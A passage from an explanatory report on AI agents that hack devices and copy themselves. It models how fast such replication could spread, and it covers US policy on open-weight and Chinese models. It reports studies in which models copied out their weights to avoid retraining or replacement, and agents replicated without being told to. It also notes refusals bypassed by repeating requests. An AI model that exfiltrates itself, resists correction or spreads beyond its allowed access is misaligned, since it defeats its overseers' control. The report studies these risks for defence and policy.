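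Other experts take the possibility more seriously. Geo News quotes Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver, who is troubled by the idea of a worm that can improvise ways to hijack devices and thinks it might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thinks the scenario is reasonable to study but warns against treating it as a prediction, because nobody knows how likely it is. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027. Bailey also expects self-replicating models to arrive, though perhaps not in the form Anthropic describes.

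The critics accept the experimental results and mostly dispute how far they support the warning. Anthropic may benefit from publicity, and Engadget notes that it filed to sell shares to the public soon after the study. Canal thinks worry about reckless competitors is a likelier motive. Martin's charge applies more to the headline claim that small models may be "months away" than to the study itself, which reports the small models' failures and the simplified conditions. Researchers could check the first half of the projection by running new small models on the eight-device test. If the models passed, researchers still wouldn't know whether they could get into devices that require a password.

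### Copying without an instruction

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the agent to copy itself. They measured capability, meaning whether an agent can replicate if it tries. They did not test whether it would try without being told to, which researchers call propensity. Propensity matters much more for rogue agents than for worms that people release deliberately.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents under operational pressure would replicate without being told to. The agents had access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software for starting and managing many copies of a program. Over half of the models attempted to replicate, according to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. This is worrying for companies that let agents manage their own computing resources. But the agents already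 had access to the cluster, and an agent could start extra copies there simply because it thought they would help with its task, so the result is much weaker evidence that the same agents would break into a stranger's computer.

In other experiments, more specific circumstances triggered copying. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that they would be replaced. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as the models became more capable. Unprompted copying therefore seems to depend heavily on the situation.

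Even a low rate of self-replication could matter for a model with many users. Suppose an agent tries to replicate in one of every 10,000 tasks and succeeds in 20% of those attempts. At a million tasks a day, it would make 20 unrequested copies of itself daily. Both rates are invented, and the success rate would be much lower against well-defended machines.

An agent without human help would also have to keep its copies running. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that researchers consider access to servers and the money to pay for them major obstacles. Server rental companies usually require payment and sometimes proof of identity, and the models in RepliBench had trouble with identity checks. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may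 be more likely inside a system already built to run powerful models, such as an AI company's own. The Agent Matrix experiment is closer to that situation than any of the break-in tests because its agents did not have to find or pay for machines.

### A checklist for new results

Suppose a company announces that its model copied itself to nine out of ten machines. An analyst should ask:

- Who chose the targets? If the prompt named them, the model did not have to find a host, and the result gives no indication of how many suitable machines it could find on the internet.
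- How weak were they? An open port with no password tests very little hacking. A patched machine with monitoring, and with somebody ready to respond, would be a much harder test.
- Whose weights did the agent copy? If it installed a weaker model, the next generation may not be able to continue.
- Where did the directing model run? If it stayed on the company's server, switching off that server might have stopped all nine copies from spreading further.
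- Did the copies make more copies? Nine machines infected from one starting point are weaker evidence of self-sustaining spread than a chain of nine.
- What did the harness supply? Ready-made attack instructions or repeated hints would make the model seem more capable than it is, while a basic harness could hide what it can do.
- Which attempts counted? The company may have left out refusals, restarted failed runs or reported the best of ten tries.
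- Did anyone tell the agent to replicate? If so, the result is evidence of what a person could do with the model, and the chance that it would copy itself unprompted needs a separate test.

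## Estimating how fast and how far it could spread

An AI system that can copy itself may still die out if defenders, power cuts and restarts remove its copies faster than it makes new ones. Laboratory results can support estimates that the number of copies doubles in under an hour or in several days, depending mainly on the machines it runs on.

### The reproduction number

The simplest growth model has one formula:

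R = s × L / T

R is the reproduction number, the average number of new working copies that one copy produces before something removes it. The chance that a copying attempt succeeds is s, the average life of a copy is L, and the time each attempt takes is T. An average copy has time for L/T attempts.

Suppose a copy lasts ten days, each attempt to spread takes two days, and 40% of attempts succeed. Each copy then makes five attempts and produces two successors on average, so R is 2 and the population grows. If defenders cut the average life to four days, R falls to 0.8. A hundred copies would leave 80 successors, then 64, and the population would eventually die out, even though nobody had found a way to stop an individual copy from spreading. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes the same condition, reporting that a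 network of hijacked devices could keep growing if those devices infected enough others.

R determines whether a population grows, but how fast it grows depends on s and T. If no copies are removed, their number multiplies by 1 + s in each period T, so it doubles every T if every attempt succeeds.

A replicator with an R above 1 can still fail early, because its first copy may disappear before making another. If removal is equally likely at any moment, the chance that a single copy's descendants eventually die out is 1/R. At an R of 2, half the outbreaks that began with one copy would die out. A deliberate release that began with ten copies would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of dying out, which makes it more dangerous than a single escaped agent with the same abilities.

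Growth slows as suitable hosts run out. If a replicator picks targets at random and half the suitable machines already have a copy, half of its otherwise successful attempts are wasted, so an R of 2 falls to 1 and growth stops. The Toronto worm reached, on average, 62% of its 33-machine network in a week. Import AI (2026) multiplies the worm's success rates for finding a weakness, exploiting it and copying itself, and gets about 37% for a full attack. The worm probably reached a larger share than that because it could retry machines, so s for one attempt can be much lower than the share of machines a replicator eventually reaches.

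An analyst also has to decide what counts as a copy, since many machines in the Toronto network relied on a model running elsewhere. If 1,000 infected machines contained only ten copies of the model, L would be the average life of those ten copies.

### Slammer's doubling time

Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, is the usual example of fast spread. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

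The growth model fits Slammer well, although almost all of the worm's attempts to spread failed. It sent itself to random internet addresses, and with 75,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses, about one attempt in 57,000 could succeed. The average copy made around 4,000 attempts a second, so it would infect a new machine about every 14 seconds. Because each new copy also started spreading immediately, the number of infected machines would double in about ten seconds, which is close to the measured figure.

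Slammer could make so many attempts because it fit in a single 404-byte packet and used the same attack every time. An AI replicator has to transfer large amounts of data and plan, which makes T much longer, but s can be higher for each machine it chooses.

### The slow case, on hijacked TV boxes

Anthropic's October 2026 study gives the best figures for a replicator on cheap devices. Anthropic ran Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has about 26 billion weights, on 15 TV boxes. It estimated how long a model would take to set up inference, using the speed of the boxes and the amount of text that models had produced while doing this in other experiments. Tom's Hardware reports estimates of 71 to 150 hours for Gemma and 28 to 51 hours for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

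Most of that time is spent producing text. At 0.39 tokens a second, 71 to 150 hours is enough for about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. Sending the weights would add little time. If Gemma's files compressed to about 13 gigabytes, a home connection uploading at 10 megabits a second would send them in about three hours.

Anthropic estimated the possible size of such a population from Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million cheap Android devices at its peak. If each copy of Gemma ran on a group of 15 devices, two million devices could hold about 133,000 copies. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. If every attempt succeeded and nothing removed a copy, the population would grow as follows.

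| Doublings | Copies | Devices | Days at 71 hours each | Days at 150 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 480 | 15 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 15,360 | 30 | 63 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 491,520 | 44 | 94 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 1,966,080 | 50 | 106 |

The replicator would therefore take about 50 to 106 days to fill a network as large as Kimwolf. Defenders would have more than half of that time before it passed 1,024 copies, but until then it would occupy fewer than 16,000 devices around the world, which would be hard to notice among millions of ordinary infections.

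Even 50 days is optimistic for the replicator, because Anthropic's estimate covers only setting up inference, and a full copying attempt also includes finding and breaking into 15 devices. The boxes Anthropic used had 4 gigabytes of memory, which Tom's Hardware calls a relative luxury for such devices. Boxes with less memory would have to work in larger groups. Anthropic's boxes were also on one local network, and hijacked boxes in different homes would exchange data more slowly, which would lengthen T further.

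A replicator could spread faster if it saved the commands for setting up one kind of box and reused them, so later copies wouldn't need to spend days on the same problem. The notes that copies left for their successors in Anthropic's study were a limited version of this. According to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, they raised the 9-billion-weight Qwen model's success rate at setting up inference from 45% to between 61% and 84%. A complete script could reduce T from days to hours on identical boxes, but setting up an unfamiliar device would still be slow work for the model.

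### What a full-sized network could do

All 133,000 copies together would produce only as much output as about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors, which *volny.centrum.cz* describes as the most such a network could provide. Renting two H100s costs $5 to $8 an hour, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the paper by Palisade Research, so renting 40 would cost about $2,400 to $3,800 a day. A criminal would find it much easier to rent computing power than to infect two million TV boxes to get it.

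Such a network could still be dangerous. Mirai's devices did little computing, but in 2016 its operators used them to flood an internet company with traffic and cut off access to Amazon, PayPal and other sites. A replicator could do the same through two million home connections, but each copy could do little reasoning. One copy on 15 boxes would produce about 34,000 tokens a day, and during the growth phase it would need nearly all of them to make its next copy.

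Copies of an AI agent can work at the same time, so the total work required doesn't by itself determine how long the spread would take. Tom's Hardware doubts the threat partly because infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 "agent-years", even at 28 hours for each device. That is about 56 million hours of work, which 64,000 copies would finish in about five weeks.

The 6,300 figure is also based on every device needing its own installation of the model. With one copy for every 15 devices and 71 to 150 hours per copy, the total is about 1,100 to 2,300 agent-years. Half of that work would happen during the last doubling, when about 65,000 copies would be working at once. Agent-years help estimate how much computing the spread would use, but the number and length of the doublings determine when it would finish.

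### How device losses change the slow case

Real botnets constantly lose devices because owners unplug, restart or replace them. These losses are especially serious for a model split across 15 devices if each holds a necessary part.

Suppose each box has a 2% chance of dropping out on any given day, and losing one box stops the copy. The 2% is an invented figure and means that a box would last about 50 days on average. The chance that all 15 survive a day is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, so a copy would last about 80 hours on average. With T between 71 and 150 hours, R would range from 0.53 to 1.13 if every attempt succeeded. If 84% succeeded, the best rate for the smaller model in Anthropic's test, R would range from 0.45 to 0.95.

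The true values would be lower, because the formula counts unfinished attempts as partial successes. A copy that stops after 60 hours of a 71-hour job has produced nothing. Of 100 copies, only about 41 would survive for 71 hours. Even if all 41 succeeded, there would be 82 copies at the end, and the population would continue to shrink.

Replacing lost devices would change this result. A single spare box would raise a copy's average life from 80 hours to about 155 hours. If the replicator could also find a new spare within a day on average, a copy would last about 17 days. R would then be between 2.7s and 5.7s, high enough for steady growth if most attempts succeeded. The replicator would need to detect each loss and move part of the model to another box while the model was still running. Anthropic did not test whether it could do this.

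Using fewer boxes would also help a copy last longer. If Qwen3.5-9B needed three boxes, another invented figure, a copy would last about 400 hours on average. With its shorter set-up time of 28 to 51 hours, R would be between about 8s and 14s. But s is close to zero for the full process while small models still need a larger one to direct them, so a longer life would make little difference today. If small models learn to complete the sequence reliably, they could go from negligible spread to rapid growth without any change in the devices.

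### The fast case, on powerful servers

Copying is much faster on servers with data-centre processors. Palisade found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and its chain across four countries completed three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each.

Palisade also built a public simulator that uses its measured times and success rates. In one simulated scenario, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. That is nearly 14 doublings, or one every 53 minutes. The growth model gives a similar result with Opus 4.6's 81% success rate if each attempt takes 45 minutes. Twelve hours then allows 16 rounds, and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,300.

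The result depends heavily on the success rate, s, and the time per attempt, T. If each attempt took 60 minutes instead of 45, there would be about 1,200 copies after 12 hours. With 45-minute attempts and the 33% success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, the best open-weight model Palisade tested, there would be about 96 copies after 12 hours. But these changes mostly affect timing, since a replicator with a 33% success rate could still reach 13,000 copies in about 25 hours.

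The result depends mainly on the assumption that the supply of targets is unlimited. If only 500 suitable servers were within reach, there could never be more than 500 copies, whatever the values of s and T. The researchers call the simulation an upper limit and say that stronger defences would stop most attempts immediately.

A shortage of suitable hardware is likely. Qwen3.5-122B, the model that Opus installed, ran on two H100s. Thirteen thousand copies would need 26,000 H100s, which have about 650 times the computing power of the whole TV-box network. Even if the transfer took up an entire 45-minute attempt, moving the model's 119 gigabytes would require a connection of more than 350 megabits a second. Palisade says that the fraction of internet-facing servers with suitable processors is still small.

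The simulation also leaves out the time needed to find these servers. If each copy needed an extra day to find a suitable, vulnerable server, reaching 13,000 copies would take about 16 days instead of 12 hours, even with Opus's success rate and no removals. If each search took a week, reaching that number would take nearly four months, longer than in the slow case.

The 81% success rate also would not apply to later generations if the Qwen copies worked alone. At Qwen's rate of 19%, 16 rounds would produce about 16 copies. Opus could direct each new break-in, but then Anthropic could end the spread by closing the accounts involved.

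Removal alone would stop the fast case only if it were very quick. At an 81% success rate and 45 minutes per attempt, R falls below 1 only if the average copy lasts less than about 56 minutes. Palisade cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Using that as a rough value for L gives an R of about 260, although owners would probably notice two fully occupied H100s sooner than a quiet human intruder.

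An R of 260 would also require each copy to find hundreds of suitable servers, so the formula overestimates the spread when such servers are scarce. A longer search gives defenders more time. If finding each target took a week, defenders could stop the growth by removing copies in less than nine days on average.

### How many copies money could pay for

The chain of events METR describes for rogue replication includes agents earning money and renting computing power. Agents that rent don't need to break into suitable servers, and they can set up each copy more easily. But they have to pay rent for as long as each copy runs, so their income limits how many copies can run at once.

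An A100, an older Nvidia processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B, rents for $1 to $2 an hour at the prices Palisade gives. Each copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to stay online, and more to pay for another copy. Rent of $100 million a year would support about 5,700 to 11,400 copies, and 133,000 copies would need about $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion a year. These figures leave out failed attempts, closed accounts and every other expense, so they are upper limits on the number of copies each budget could support.

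It is much less clear how an agent would earn the money. TechRadar reports that Anthropic suggested a replicator could sell its services on a freelancing site. Customers can already run the same open-weight model at the same rental price, so an agent that sold only the model's output would struggle to make a profit. It would need to either steal or do work that people pay considerably more for. Fraud could fund rapid growth, but companies and banks would have a strong reason to trace it.

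A replicator could also use stolen accounts to pay for a sudden burst of copies. In the worst cases Google investigated, thieves ran up bills of $100,000 a day. That much could rent roughly 2,100 to 4,200 A100s, if the replicator could spend it on processors. But it would have only a day or so to find another source of money before the victim noticed the bill, and thousands of copies would need to move at the same time.

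### Which inputs matter most

The table ranks the inputs by how much they change the result and how little anyone knows about them.

| Rank | Input | Range in the examples | Effect on the estimate | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suitable hosts within reach | Two million TV boxes; an unknown number of servers | Limits the final size, and scarcity lengthens every attempt | Past botnets are a guide for cheap devices; very poor for servers |
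| 2 | Life of a copy, L | 80 hours to 17 days | Decides whether the slow case grows or dies out | No measurements for an AI replicator outside a laboratory |
| 3 | Time per attempt, T | 45 minutes to 150 hours, or longer with a search | Changes the speed about 200-fold | Good for installation; poor for finding hosts |
| 4 | Success rate, s | Near zero to 81% | Delays the fast case; can stop the slow one | Many tests, nearly all against weak targets |
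| 5 | Income | $24 to $48 a day for each rented A100 | Limits only copies that pay rent | Good for prices; poor for what an agent could earn |

The success rate strongly affects the estimate, but it ranks fourth because researchers have measured it more often than the other inputs. It is the most important input for small models, and an analyst should update it whenever a new small model appears. T has a wider range, but mostly because of hardware differences that an analyst can identify in advance.

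The number of suitable hosts is the most useful thing to measure next. Kimwolf is a reasonable starting point for TV boxes. According to *volny.centrum.cz*, some of the devices it exploited shipped with an open debugging port, the same weakness Anthropic simulated. For servers, researchers could scan for machines that seem to have powerful processors, then check with their owners how many had a weakness a current model could exploit. If the count were in the hundreds, 13,000 copies would be impossible without better hacking or smaller models. The next thing to test would be search time if the count were in the tens of thousands.

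## Deciding what to control before a model is released

Estimates of spread start from a model that is already in circulation, but developers and governments can act earlier. With open weights, the last good chance to act is just before publication, because copies stay usable afterwards and operators who break the law will ignore a ban. In late 2026 US politicians were debating country rules, which restrict models according to where their developer is, and capability rules, which require tests of any powerful model, whoever built it.

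### Rules based on the developer's country

Several bills would keep Chinese models out of the US government. In May 2025, Senators Bill Cassidy and Jacky Rosen proposed barring federal contractors from using DeepSeek on government contracts. One reason Cassidy's office gave, in *Cassidy, Rosen Introduce Legislation to Protect Sensitive Federal Data from DeepSeek* (2025), is that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to share the data it collects with the Chinese government. The latest action listed on wtfvote.us's page for the bill, the *Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025*, is its referral to a Senate committee.

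The list of models from adversarial nations is part of a different bill, the No Adversarial AI Act. It would stop executive agencies from using AI from companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exemptions for purposes such as research, according to ThePrint's *US lawmakers propose to introduce ‘No Adversarial AI Act’*. EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies* adds that a federal procurement council would publish the list and update it every 180 days. A newer House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that sponsors introduced the bill on 1 October 2026 and that it is now with a committee.

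Sanctions would punish Chinese developers for distillation, which here means training on American models' outputs. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for companies whose covert, large-scale distillation amounted to theft. Distillation is legal and common (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*), so officials would have to show why a particular case was theft. The BLADE Act would have the Commerce Department publish a list of offenders, which would face export controls and financial sanctions (Nextgov, *Tech Bills of the Week*, 2026). In November lawmakers circulated a version of the act for possible inclusion in the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

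In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, White House officials were considering wider measures: sanctions on Chinese AI companies, security warnings, and an order making American companies liable for the Chinese models they host. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* says these could add up to a ban. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says officials preferred to ban particular models.

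By mid-November, Trump administration officials were discussing a much milder requirement for companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.

Since 19 November, a country-based rule has required certain data centres outside China to have a licence to rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule restricts access to hardware for training new models but does not restrict the use of existing ones.

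### What these rules would stop

The delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. If the US government banned American companies from using Kimi K3, DoorDash would comply, but a ransomware gang with its own copy would not. Amodei makes this argument in the statement on Anthropic's website, noting that people who misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

A ban that also covered hosting would inconvenience some attackers. Both ToxNetV2 and LAMEHUG accessed Chinese models through American platforms, and their operators would have had to find another supplier or run the models themselves. But the attackers could switch to an American open-weight model such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and malware that queries several models would use the next one.

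The ban could also make abuse harder to notice. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that if large cloud companies stopped offering Chinese models, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers". A large provider can usually identify a customer and close their account, while a less careful one may keep no useful records.

Measures that slow training are more likely to affect what criminals can download, because they act before the weights exist. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date. The delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), and the computing rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a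 year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

These delays have limits. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the computing rule to affect mainly pretraining, the expensive first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Developers can still improve the models they already have. Z.ai built GLM-5.4, released in late November, on an existing model and claimed that it matched models about three or four times its size. Z.ai and DeepSeek are also working with the Chinese company Huawei on systems that use Huawei's chips.

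### Keeping suspected flaws out of government systems

Rules based on a model's country of origin are most useful when the people they cover will obey them, as government employees and contractors usually will. An agency can reasonably refuse a model because it does not trust the developer, even if nobody has found a planted flaw. Capability tests cannot rule out a hidden trigger, so an agency that waited for proof would be accepting the risk.

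Planted flaws and data leaks are separate risks. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's own service sends data to DeepSeek, but an agency that runs the published weights on its own servers does not. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers to keep its data separate. This addresses the risk of a leak, but a planted flaw would still be in the weights wherever the model ran.

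A ban on named models would miss many derivatives. Composer 2, a model in the coding tool Cursor, started as a version of Kimi, and an agency that bought Cursor might not have known this. Reuters also found a US government website using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. Hugging Face counted 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, 32,000 to 38,000 would appear between updates of a list revised every 180 days. A more workable rule would cover every derivative of a banned model and require suppliers to disclose which model they started from.

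Even a perfectly enforced ban would not prevent every planted flaw, because an outsider could poison an American developer's training data. Agencies would still need to limit what any model can do with sensitive files.

### Rules based on what a model can do

The US government's current testing programme is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to create a framework that lets developers give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. In August the White House told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

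That exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. The developer of a closed model can fix problems after release, but problems in an open-weight model have to be found beforehand. The exemption does avoid asking Chinese companies to volunteer for American government tests, which many would probably refuse. CAISI and AISI still tested Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights, but they had no power to delay the release.

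American closed models face closer supervision in practice. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, although the White House denied approving releases. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, a group of senators complained that this unpredictable approach gives buyers more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models. If they are right, controls on closed models alone could increase the use of models that nobody can withdraw.

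Several proposals would make testing compulsory. One of them, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before release, and again after major changes. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill is with two House committees.

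Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to a September report (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring government tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computation (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Such a threshold is easy to define in advance, but training computation is a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much training computation as GPT-5, yet it scored 148 on Epoch's capabilities index against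 GPT-5's 150. A threshold just low enough to include GPT-5 would have missed Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model of nearly the same ability. Governments could instead use quick preliminary tests to decide which models need a full examination.

The full examination must also cover what users can turn the model into. Testers who examine an open-weight model only as its developer supplies it may record a refusal that somebody could remove the next day. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained copies to carry out malicious tasks and measured how dangerous they became. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe this test in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, but object that OpenAI set its own standard and judged the result without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability and published no comparable tests.

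A country's testing law could stop its own developers from releasing a dangerous model, but it could not make a foreign developer such as China's Moonshot AI withhold weights, and it would not apply to a stolen model. The global testing that Amodei wants would need China's cooperation. He thinks China may cooperate on biological weapons because it would also suffer from their use.

| Measure | US status in early December 2026 | What it could stop | What it would miss |
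|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models in government | Bills before Congress | Some planted flaws and data leaks in agencies | Criminals, and flaws in other countries' models |
| Sanctions over distillation | Threatened; possible addition to the defence bill | Some improvements to future Chinese models | Weights already published |
| Restrictions on companies' use of Chinese models | Under discussion; disclosure is the latest idea | Some law-abiding companies' reliance on them | Operators outside the law |
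| Limits on overseas computing | In force since 19 November | Some large training runs, at least for a time | Existing models and training on other chips |
| Voluntary testing | Ordered in June; Chinese open-weight models exempt | Releases that a developer agrees to delay | Developers who don't take part |
| Compulsory testing | Bills and drafts in Congress | Dangerous releases by developers under US law | Foreign releases, leaks and thefts |

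### Safeguards for published weights

A developer can also try to make the weights less dangerous. Most developers rely on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests and is often easy to reverse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and that testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times, without having to alter the weights. After the release of gpt-oss, users made hundreds of versions without its refusals, despite OpenAI's testing.

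Developers can also filter the training data, removing dangerous material, such as papers on making viruses more infectious, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data, then training them further on 300 million tokens of text related to what had been removed. The models still lacked much of the dangerous knowledge, after over ten times as much further training as earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could use the information if it was in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might look it up.

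Filtering is therefore promising for specialised biology, where the dangerous documents are a small part of the data and practical details may be hard to find. It is much less suitable for hacking, because finding a flaw in software takes much of the same knowledge as fixing one, and customers want models that can write code. A government with enough text and computing power could also train a filtered model for longer than the researchers did.

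Other methods try to protect a model after it has learned something dangerous. Unlearning tries to erase specific knowledge, and tamper-resistant training tries to make a safeguard survive later changes to the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that researchers have criticised these methods for either damaging useful abilities or being too easy to get around, but think it is too early to dismiss them. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which generally means keeping some abilities in separate parts of a model. A developer could then leave the dangerous parts out of the public version, though anyone with the relevant data could try to teach the model those abilities again.

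Staged release delays publication without changing the weights. A developer might offer the model through an API first, then give the weights to verified researchers, and publish them only if nothing serious turns up. Özcan and colleagues suggest that the most capable models might never go beyond verified users. In March 2023, a Meta model leaked to the public within about a week of being released only to approved researchers. The API stage is safer because customers never hold the weights.

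### The argument over open weights

On 24 July 2026, while officials were discussing restrictions, more than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter opposing a ban on open weights. In the letter, available on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

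The main safety argument made by supporters of open weights is about concentrated power. If society depends on a few closed models, one theft or hidden failure could affect everyone, outsiders would struggle to find the problem, and a handful of companies would control a critical technology. Supporters argue that open weights let many more people look for flaws and develop safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find weaknesses first.

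Amodei agrees that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but he disputes that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In his biology example, a capable model might let somebody quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He would use tests before release to settle such questions.

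The two sides disagree more about the burden of proof than about bans, which Amodei also opposes. The signatories want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is often reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can respond once a harm appears. But if a harm is first demonstrated after an open model is released, it is too late to prevent copying. Requiring proof of safety, however, could block every capable model, because tests cannot show everything a model might eventually do with a better harness.

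The concentration argument is stronger against a ban than against testing. A ban would leave customers with only closed models, while testing could let most open ones through. Amodei's proposal would also exempt less capable models made by start-ups and universities. Testing could still favour large companies if it were slow or expensive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, fear regulatory capture, in which established companies shape safety rules to keep out competitors.

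Anthropic has a commercial interest, but so do Microsoft and Google, which sell access to open models. OpenAI signed the letter, but the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

In 2024 NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models, collect evidence about their risks and prepare to act if that evidence changed, without restricting the models immediately. That was sensible for the models of the time, which were much less capable of hacking than current ones. Because it depended on the evidence, the advice gives only limited support to people who oppose any restriction now.

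Others would put most of the effort into preparing society. Helen Toner of Georgetown University argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that dangerous abilities become cheaper to reproduce over time, so governments should use the period before these abilities spread to adapt. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and warn that restricting models would concentrate power and create single points of failure. As one form of preparation, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, which helps whichever model a customer used. How well preparation can replace restriction depends on how long preparation takes and how soon open models with dangerous abilities arrive.

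### How far open models are behind

Open models were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, according to a May analysis by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* pages. This is an average for general ability. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, so these figures show no sign that the overall gap was closing.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks. In a simulated network attack, which testers later also gave Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but it did worse in the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5,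 which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore probably more than seven months.

Open models may be further behind than most benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting fully for this would turn a four-month estimate into nearly eight months. The right correction is probably smaller, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may make them perform worse.

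Lower prices partly make up for the lag. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the network attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. More attempts help when success depends partly on luck, but they do little if the model lacks a necessary skill.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of two closed models that showed a large jump in hacking ability, appeared in April 2026. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would match it between August and November. AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will reproduce that jump, and Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models in July. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot AI could also lengthen the gap, at least until Chinese chips improve.

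Only defenders with access to the closed models can use this time directly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, who could look for flaws in their own software months before criminals had anything similar. A hospital outside the group would have to wait for software companies to find and fix the flaws before it could install the updates.

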